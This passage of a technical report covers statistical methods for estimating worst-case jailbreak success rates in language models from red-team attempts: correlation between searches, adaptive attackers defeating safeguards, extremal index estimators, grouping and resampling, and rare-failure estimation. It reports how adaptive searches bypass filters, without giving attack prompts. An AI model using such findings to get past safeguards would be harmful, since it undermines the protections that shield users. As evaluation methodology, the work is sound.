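If 100 independent attempts at a request all fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on its success rate, but if the 100 responses all come from one attempt, the result is compatible with almost any success rate. A hundred separate attempts can also produce identical responses if a filter blocks them all, because filters often return a standard refusal. A low count of distinct responses therefore doesn't always indicate an error.

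### Replicates of a search with no safeguard

A high correlation between two attacks or safeguards does not by itself show that they share a mechanism. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (August 2026), Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how much correlation arises without any safeguard. They ran the same automated search three times, with different random numbers each time, on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. The target was Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training. They then recorded which requests each run succeeded on and correlated the results across runs.

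The three pairs of runs had correlations of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, averaging 0.620. Most of the correlation comes from differences between the requests. In a statistical model fitted to the results with and without safeguards, the request being pursued accounted for 69% of the variance in success. The runs were independent in that none used another's results, but the same requests were easy or hard in all of them.

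The figure of 0.62 is the correlation between two exchangeable attempts at the same request, where each attempt is a whole search. It is near the top of the range that Feng and colleagues' fits imply for simpler attempts, 0.06 to 0.63. For estimating the average success rate, three searches at each of 100 requests are therefore as informative as 300/(1 + 2 × 0.62), or about 134, independent searches at separate requests. Even unlimited searches at the same 100 requests would not raise this number above 161, because the uncertainty about which requests are in the set would remain.

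Alotaibi and Ahmed used 0.620, the average correlation between two searches with no safeguard, to judge whether different safeguards fail on the same requests. They excluded one safeguard that blocked almost everything, which left 15 pairs of safeguards with correlations between 0.488 and 0.646. The highest is only 0.026 above the no-safeguard average, well within the scatter of the three runs, so these correlations don't by themselves show that the safeguards share many weaknesses. After adjusting for how often the search broke each request without a safeguard, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

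The same caution applies when two red teams attack the same requests and get similar results. The similarity may come only from the requests, and it may disappear in a deployment where people pursue other goals.

Replicate correlations are also hard to measure precisely. On Llama-2-7b-chat, a model that refuses more readily, the search broke only about 15 requests in 100, and the three pairs of runs had correlations of 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. With only two runs, the researchers would have had just the first correlation and drawn a conclusion that the third run overturned. The requests also accounted for less of the variance, about 50%.

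Most of the variation between runs came from the search rather than the grading. Two gradings of the same Vicuna responses had an average correlation of 0.926.

### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker changes both the distribution of attempts and the dependence between them. An extremal index applies only when the distribution stays fixed, and it can lower a forecast but not raise it.

Suppose an attacker in the running example learns slowly, so that attempt number i scores 0.1 × log i higher than it would have without learning. The gain is only 1.15 by the 100,000th attempt. Because the tail line has slope −2, learning multiplies the chance that attempt i exceeds a high level by i^0.2. Adding these chances over n attempts gives about n^1.2/1.2 times the chance for a single attempt without learning.

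Even if the attempts were otherwise independent, the maximum of n attempts would match that of 3.3n ordinary attempts at n = 1,000 and 8.3n at n = 100,000. The forecast worst-query risk for 100,000 attempts would rise from 0.87 to 0.95. An extremal index could not produce this correction, because it is a constant no greater than 1, while this multiplier is above 1 and grows with n.

Recent comparisons show much larger changes than this. On the weakly protected model, Alotaibi and Ahmed found that plain requests succeeded less than a tenth of the time, a fixed attack about a third of the time, and an adaptive search about three quarters of the time. One safeguard blocked every prompt from the fixed attack but none from the adaptive search.

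The effect of adaptation also varies between attackers, so a developer cannot measure it once and apply the same factor to every attacker. Only one safeguard stopped nearly all of the first search's attempts, letting 3% succeed. It let 19% succeed against a different kind of search that had one thirtieth of the budget.

Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) compares single-message attacks with multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker can respond to what the model has said. Multi-turn attacks succeeded more often against some models and less often against others. The gap between the two success rates ranged from −35 to +55 percentage points, so a model's result in one test was a poor guide to its result in the other.

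The attackers' methods also change between evaluations. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models in expert tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Davies also says that attacks became more sophisticated as defences improved. A tail line fitted before such a change does not describe the new safeguards or attacks.

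Timm and colleagues left adaptive methods out of FAR.AI's test because searching against a live model is practical for a handful of prompts but not for 1,500 variants and hundreds of requests. They note that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore least informative about adaptive attacks, which are the main concern for those models.

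A red team can get independent data by treating each whole search as a single attempt. Searches that start from scratch are independent for a fixed model and request, so the best score from each could serve as one data point. But a red team that can run only three searches per request, as in the replicate study, has three data points for each request, which is far too few to fit a tail.

### A robustness score that needed no attacker

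Because results depend so heavily on the attacker, researchers have also tried to estimate the worst case without one. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used extreme value theory to do this for image classifiers in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Their score, CLEVER, estimates how much an image must change before a network could misclassify it. A successful attack gives only an upper limit on that amount, since a better attack might need a smaller change. CLEVER was meant to estimate a lower limit that holds for every attack.

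Let g be the network's margin, its score for the current answer minus its score for some wrong answer, and let L be the steepest slope of the margin anywhere near the image. A change to the image smaller than g/L cannot raise the wrong answer's score above the current answer's. To estimate L, the researchers measured the slope at 1,024 random points near the image and kept the largest value, then repeated this 500 times. They fitted the Weibull law, the limit law for maxima of bounded values, to the 500 maxima and used its upper end as the estimate.

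The draws were independent by construction, and the fitted law passed a goodness-of-fit test for nearly all images, but the score was still sometimes too high to be a lower limit. In the hardest test, the score for 25% of the images on one of three large networks exceeded the size of a change that an attack had already found. This happened for at most 4% of images on the other two networks. Weng and colleagues point out that the excess was fairly small.

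Goodfellow (2018) raised a more basic objection in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*. Suppose a network first rounds each pixel to one of a few hundred levels. Its output is then flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. Random points nearly always land on the flat parts, where the slope is zero, so the network's CLEVER robustness score is extremely high even though rounding has barely changed its answers.

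CLEVER's theory excludes sudden jumps but allows the very steep, narrow ramps that Goodfellow used in their place. If a random point had a one-in-ten-million chance of landing on a ramp, all 512,000 sampled points would miss the ramps about 95% of the time, which is an occupancy error.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied later that year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that they intended the score for designers who know how their network processes an image and can therefore calculate the slopes as if the rounding step were absent. When they did this for a large network with two kinds of input processing, the scores were slightly lower than for the unprocessed network, so the processing no longer inflated them. They concluded that this resolved the objection.

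It does so for a known rounding step. But Goodfellow had already said that a user who knows about the problem may be able to remove it, and was more concerned about users who don't know and receive a good score with no warning that it is wrong.

Red teams can have the same problem with language models. If a filter blocks almost every query from the generator, even the ten highest elicitation probabilities may mainly reflect how the filter behaves on ordinary attempts. Even if the draws are independent and the tail line is straight, the fit may not apply to an attacker who learns to get past the filter and faces only the model behind it.

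## Checking a set of attempts for dependence and correcting the estimate

After a red-team campaign, an evaluator can measure how strongly the attempts depend on one another and adjust the forecast. Most of the tools come from fields such as hydrology and finance, where floods and market losses tend to cluster. Nobody appears to have tried the full procedure below on a language model. It requires a score for each attempt, such as the elicitation score, and a record of how the red team produced the attempt.

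| Step | Error it could catch | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Group attempts that share a template, author or starting prompt | Counting near-copies as separate evidence | Standard practice in surveys, but the best grouping for prompts is unknown |
| 2. Compare the groups with randomly shuffled ones | Clustering of high scores | Established for time series, untested on red-team attempts |
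| 3. Refit the tail line to each group's highest score | A line that depends on one lucky template | Established for time series, untested on red-team attempts |
| 4. Resample whole groups | An error range that is too narrow | Established for grouped data, untested for tail lines on language models |
| 5. Leave out whole attack families | A forecast that fails for new kinds of attack | Established for prediction in general, barely tested for tail lines |
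| 6. Estimate rare failures without a tail line | A tail that bends | Tested on language models, but only small ones |

### Estimators of the extremal index

*Clustering of extreme values* (Ferreira, 2023) surveys ways to estimate the extremal index θ from a time series. Most of them require choosing a high level u and a rule for deciding which scores above u belong to the same cluster. For example, if attempts 3, 4, 6, 31, 32 and 70 in a log of 100 score above u, the rule determines how to group those six attempts into clusters.

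- The blocks estimator cuts the log into equal blocks and divides the number of blocks that contain an exceedance by the number of exceedances. With blocks of ten, the six exceedances fall in three blocks, so the estimate is 0.5.
- The runs estimator ends a cluster after a set number of consecutive low scores, then divides the number of clusters by the number of exceedances. If it takes five low scores to end a cluster, there are three clusters and the estimate is again 0.5. If one low score is enough, there are four clusters and the estimate is 0.67.
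- The intervals estimator, which Ferro and Segers (2003), in *Inference for clusters of extreme values*, introduced, needs no cluster rule. It uses only the gaps between exceedances, here 1, 2, 25, 1 and 38.

To see how the intervals estimator works, multiply each gap by the share of attempts that exceed u. At high levels, this rescaled gap is close to zero with probability 1 − θ, because the next exceedance belongs to the same cluster. Otherwise it follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/θ. The average rescaled gap is therefore 1 and the average square is θ × 2/θ² = 2/θ, which gives

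θ ≈ 2 × (average gap)² / (average squared gap).

For the five gaps in the example, the result is 0.87 without the small-sample correction that the published estimator adds. The same six exceedances give estimates of 0.5, 0.67 and 0.87.

Larger samples reduce the noise but not necessarily the bias. In Ferreira's simulations of a sequence with a true θ of 0.5, the runs estimates averaged 0.43 and the intervals estimates 0.50. For another sequence with a true θ of 0.75, the intervals estimates averaged almost 1, which wrongly implies almost no clustering. For an autoregressive sequence with a true θ of 1, the runs estimates averaged 0.59 and the intervals estimates 0.67, and the runs method's confidence intervals contained the true value in only 0.4% of simulations.

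That last error matters less for a forecast than it seems. Clustering can be real at the levels an evaluator can observe and fade only at much higher ones, as it does with normal scores. An evaluator should therefore estimate θ at several levels and check whether it rises with the level. If it does, the value measured at the one-in-100 level is too low for a forecast at the one-in-100,000 level.

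*A Sliding Blocks Estimator for the Extremal Index* (Robert, Segers and Ferro, 2008) shows that overlapping blocks estimate the index more precisely and with less bias than separate blocks do. But overlapping blocks require ordered data, and most sets of prompts have no order.

### Groups in place of time order

Families of prompts can replace blocks. A family might contain all attempts from one template, all variants of one starting prompt (the seed), or all prompts that a program classifies as similar in wording.

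The simple blocks ratio needs an adjustment, because large groups can contain several exceedances by chance. Suppose 10,000 attempts form 200 groups of 50, and 100 attempts exceed u. If the attempts were independent, about 79 groups would contain an exceedance, so the ratio would be 0.79 instead of 1. Applying the formula P(maximum ≤ u) ≈ F(u)^(sθ) to groups of size s removes this bias:

θ ≈ log(share of groups with no exceedance) / [s × log(share of attempts at or below u)].

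The estimate of θ depends heavily on how the exceedances are grouped. In the invented example below, the evaluator groups the same 100 exceedances in three ways. The last column uses each θ to correct the running example's forecast for 100,000 queries, which is 0.87 before correction.

| Grouping | Groups with an exceedance | Estimated θ | Forecast worst-query risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 requests, 100 attempts each | 60 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
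| 200 templates, 50 attempts each | 20 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| 40 similarity groups, 250 attempts each | 8 | 0.09 | 0.62 |

Merging groups cannot increase the number of groups that contain an exceedance, so coarse groups tend to give a low θ and a less severe forecast. The evaluator should choose the grouping before seeing any grades and report results for a finer and a coarser grouping. Without evidence that deployment queries cluster in the same way, the forecast with θ = 1 is safer.

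Grouping prompts by similarity requires a cut-off for how alike two prompts must be to belong to the same group. Wording can be a poor guide to whether prompts exploit the same weakness, and so can the shared components in FAR.AI's effective sample size.

To test whether a grouping captures any dependence, the evaluator randomly reassigns the 10,000 attempts to groups of the same sizes and counts the groups with an exceedance. In the template example, repeated shuffles would give about 79 such groups, varying by about three, so the actual count of 20 is clear evidence of clustering.

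Hamidieh, Stoev and Michailidis (2010), in *On the estimation of the extremal index based on scaling and resampling*, estimate θ itself by comparing block maxima before and after shuffling the data. Their method is for heavy-tailed time series and uses the logarithms of the maxima. The logarithms of heavy-tailed data have an exponential tail, so the same calculation should work for elicitation scores with a straight tail line. If the line has slope a, clustering lowers the average group maximum by log(1/θ)/|a|. In the running example a is −2, so if the real groups' maxima average 0.5 below the shuffled ones, θ is e^(−2 × 0.5), or about 0.37.

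A shuffle cannot reveal a common factor that affects every attempt, because the shuffled groups share it too.

### Declustering and resampling whole families

Declustering means keeping only the highest score from each cluster, so that the remaining scores are nearly independent. For time series, Ferro and Segers automate this by estimating θ from the gaps between exceedances, multiplying it by the number of exceedances to get the number of clusters, and separating the clusters at the longest gaps. They warn that the choice of declustering method often significantly affects the results.

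A red team whose attempts are already grouped into families does not need to use the gaps. With 200 families of 50 attempts, the evaluator takes the highest score from each family, estimates the share of families that exceed the i-th highest of these scores as i/201, and fits the tail line to the top ten. If deployment will involve 100,000 queries in 2,000 similar families, the forecast is the score that one family in 2,000 exceeds. This method requires no estimate of θ, provided that deployment families are about the same size as those in the evaluation.

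Declustering prevents a single template from supplying all ten fitted points, but the line is then fitted to the top twentieth of families instead of the top thousandth of attempts. If the tail bends, these points may be too far from the extremes to show its final slope.

The cluster bootstrap measures how much the forecast depends on which families the red team happened to test. The evaluator draws 200 families at random with replacement, keeps all the attempts in each, and redoes the entire forecast. The evaluator repeats this a thousand times, drawing new families each time, and uses the middle 90% of the forecasts as an error range.

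Resampling individual attempts would make this range too narrow. Suppose the ten highest scores come from two families. About 13% of the cluster resamples contain neither family, so the range reflects how different the forecast would have been without them. If the evaluator resampled individual attempts, only about one resample in 20,000 would omit all ten scores.

The bootstrap resamples only the families that the red team tested, so it can't account for an untested kind of attack. It is also unreliable with only a handful of families, and if no attempt succeeded, it gives a failure rate of zero in every resample.

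### Leaving out whole attack families

The evaluator can check whether the tail line works for new kinds of attack by leaving out one technique, fitting the line to the rest, and forecasting the highest score in the technique left out. With 20 techniques of 500 attempts each, the evaluator repeats this for every technique, using the other 9,500 attempts to forecast a 90% range. If the ranges are accurate, about 18 of the 20 should contain the true maximum, and 14 or fewer would do so only about 1% of the time. This probability is for independent tests, and these are only roughly independent because they share most of their data.

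This test does not check extrapolation, because the forecast covers fewer attempts than the line was fitted to. A large error shows that the omitted technique differs from the others, not that the tail departs from a straight line. To test extrapolation and differences between techniques together, the evaluator can fit the line to two techniques and forecast the highest score among the other 18. For a baseline, the evaluator can repeat the test with attempts split at random into groups of the same sizes, 1,000 and 9,000. If errors are much larger when the evaluator splits by technique, the line does not carry over well to new techniques.

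The closest published experiment is the variant of Schwarzer and Niekum's password game in which all the evaluation prompts came from the mildest family.

Individual misses are weak evidence, because rank noise alone can cause large errors. The evaluator should look at the average error over many splits.

Leaving out families can't establish anything for certain about techniques that no red-teamer has thought of, but we can calculate the probability that one of them will be more effective than every tested technique. If G tested techniques and N new ones come from the same population, that probability is N/(G + N), whatever the shape of the tail. With 20 tested techniques and 20 new ones, it is 50%.

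### A clean test with 200 families

Suppose a red team makes 10,000 attempts in 200 families of 50, and none succeeds. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 3/10,000, or 0.03%, for the average success rate. If each family counts as one attempt, the limit is 3/200, or 1.5%.

The right figure lies between these limits because it depends on how much the success rate varies between families. Let μ be the average success rate over all families the red team could have drawn. A family with success rate p produces no success in 50 attempts with probability (1 − p)^50. The average of this probability over families is smallest when every family has the same rate. It then equals (1 − μ)^50, which gives the limit of 0.03%. The average is largest when each family always succeeds or never does. It then equals 1 − μ, which gives the limit of 1.5%. The higher limit is therefore valid for any dependence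 within families, as long as the families are independent of one another.

The Beta distribution used earlier for requests gives the values in between. Let ρ be the correlation between two attempts in the same family, and let c = ρ/(1 − ρ). For low success rates, a family of 50 is worth

k = 1 + 1/(1 + c) + 1/(1 + 2c) + … + 1/(1 + 49c)

independent attempts, and the upper limit is 3/(200k).

| Correlation ρ within a family | Independent attempts per family, k | Effective number in total | Upper 95% limit |
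|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 40.6 | 8,130 | 0.037% |
| 0.1 | 17.4 | 3,470 | 0.086% |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 900 | 0.33% |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 296 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 200 | 1.5% |

The effective number here is the number of independent attempts that would give the same limit if none succeeded. The usual formula for the precision of an average, 10,000/(1 + 49ρ), gives a different number, which at ρ = 0.1 is about 1,700, half the figure in the table.

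An evaluator can't estimate ρ from a test with no successes. The evaluator could measure elicitation probabilities and calculate how much they vary between families, but a rare dangerous family that the red team missed would raise both the average and the correlation. The evaluator could also run the same attempts on a less safe model and use its correlation, but the two models' correlations may differ. Feng and colleagues' fits imply correlations of 0.06 to 0.63 for repeated attempts at one request. If those correlations also applied here, the limit would be between 0.07% and 0.46%.

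Adding families would narrow the range much faster than adding attempts to each family. At ρ = 0.1, doubling the attempts in each family lowers the limit from 0.086% to 0.065%, while doubling the number of families lowers it to 0.043%. If the red team had spread its 10,000 attempts over 2,000 families of five, the range would run from 0.03% to 0.15%.

The number of families matters even more for worst-query risk. A family that succeeds 10% of the time has only a 0.5% chance of producing no success in 50 attempts, so the test would almost certainly expose any such family it included. But with 200 families tested, up to about 1.5% of all families could still be that dangerous. That would be up to 30 of 2,000 new families in deployment, and more attempts on the original 200 could not lower this number.

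### Cross-checks that do not use a tail line

An evaluator can also estimate the frequency of a rare failure directly and compare the result with the tail line. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared several ways to do this on small models with one, two and four layers. They used eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words, and estimated how often the model would choose a particular next token. For most combinations of model and input, they tested 256 tokens whose true probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion samples, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each method to about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

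Two of the methods used importance sampling to find inputs that made the target token more likely. One changed the probability of each input token separately, while the other took a random walk through whole inputs and could exploit combinations of tokens.

The other two methods used activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to a model's internal values instead of looking for failures. The simpler one fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The better one split each recorded set of internal values into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,000 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but the resulting estimate is right only if the two parts are independent.

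Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with a loss that is zero for a perfect answer. An estimate that is 3.9 times too low or 11 times too high gets a loss of about 1.5. These are their averages:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal fit to the score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined internal values | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
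| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, whole inputs | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but it has to find at least one failure. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of Wu and Hilton's work there, gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output, but treating the output as random makes its probability easy to estimate. Activation extrapolation could help in such cases. Even with many more samples, the recombination method did worse than importance sampling, and Wu and Hilton attribute this to the recombination method's independence assumption.

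The losses also make the methods look better than they are, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that an evaluator would not have those probabilities in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often estimated exactly zero for the rarest tokens, and the recombination method tended to overestimate.

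Parulekar and Liu added a method called multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For instance, if half the samples pass each of 20 successive levels, about one in a million passes them all. When overestimates and underestimates carried similar penalties, this method beat the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination beat splitting because its errors were usually overestimates. Splitting relies on a fitted distribution of internal values, and it can reach values that no real text would produce.

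All these tests used inputs made of independent tokens and failures that consisted of a single token, so they provide little evidence about accuracy on red-team prompts. The importance sampling of Angell and colleagues is closer to what an evaluator needs because it applies to whole harmful responses to a fixed query.

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, extrapolate from a less safe version of the model instead. They mixed Qwen 3 4B with a copy from which someone had removed the tendency to refuse. Before each token, they combined the two models' scores for every possible next token:

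mixed score = w × original model's score + (1 − w) × altered model's score.

At w = 0 the mixture complies with most harmful requests, and at w = 1 it is the original model. Pernice and Aranguri found that the logarithm of the compliance rate was roughly linear in w once the rate was below 50%. They measured the rate at values of w where compliance was common enough to observe, then extended the line to w = 1.

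The test used HarmBench requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100, and the task was to identify those it would answer at least once in 100,000 responses. The method separated the two groups as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many responses, and better than importance sampling. But the test measures only ranking, so the result would be the same if every estimate were 100 times too high. The method also extrapolates a long way. The lowest nonzero rate that 100 responses can show is 1%, so an estimate of one in 100,000 extends the line by three orders of magnitude.

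The method assumes a straight line between two models instead of a straight tail across queries. These assumptions could fail for different reasons, so agreement between the resulting estimates would be useful evidence. Pernice and Aranguri also suggest applying the method to a whole red-team campaign, where the outcome is whether any attempt succeeds. The evaluator would then run complete campaigns against several mixtures. Each campaign's result would already reflect any dependence between attempts, so this approach needs no extremal index. They have not tested it, and each campaign would count as only one sample.

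### What to report

Readers can judge a forecast of the worst case only if the evaluator reports how it was made:

- **Sampling:** how the red team produced its attempts, whether it adapted to earlier responses, which version of the model it tested, and which attackers the forecast covers.
- **Grouping:** the rule, whether the evaluator chose it before seeing the grades, the number and sizes of the groups, and the results under a finer and a coarser grouping.
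- **Effective number:** its value and its purpose, since the numbers for an average, a maximum and a test with no successes can all differ.
- **Fitted range:** the rarities that the fitted points cover and the number of families that supplied them, for example "one in 100 to one in 1,000, with ten points from four templates".
- **Extrapolated range:** the rarity that the forecast reaches, such as one in 100,000, and how many times rarer that is than anything in the evaluation set.
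- **Uncertainty:** the forecast with and without the correction for clustering, the range from resampling whole families, and the errors on families left out of the fit.
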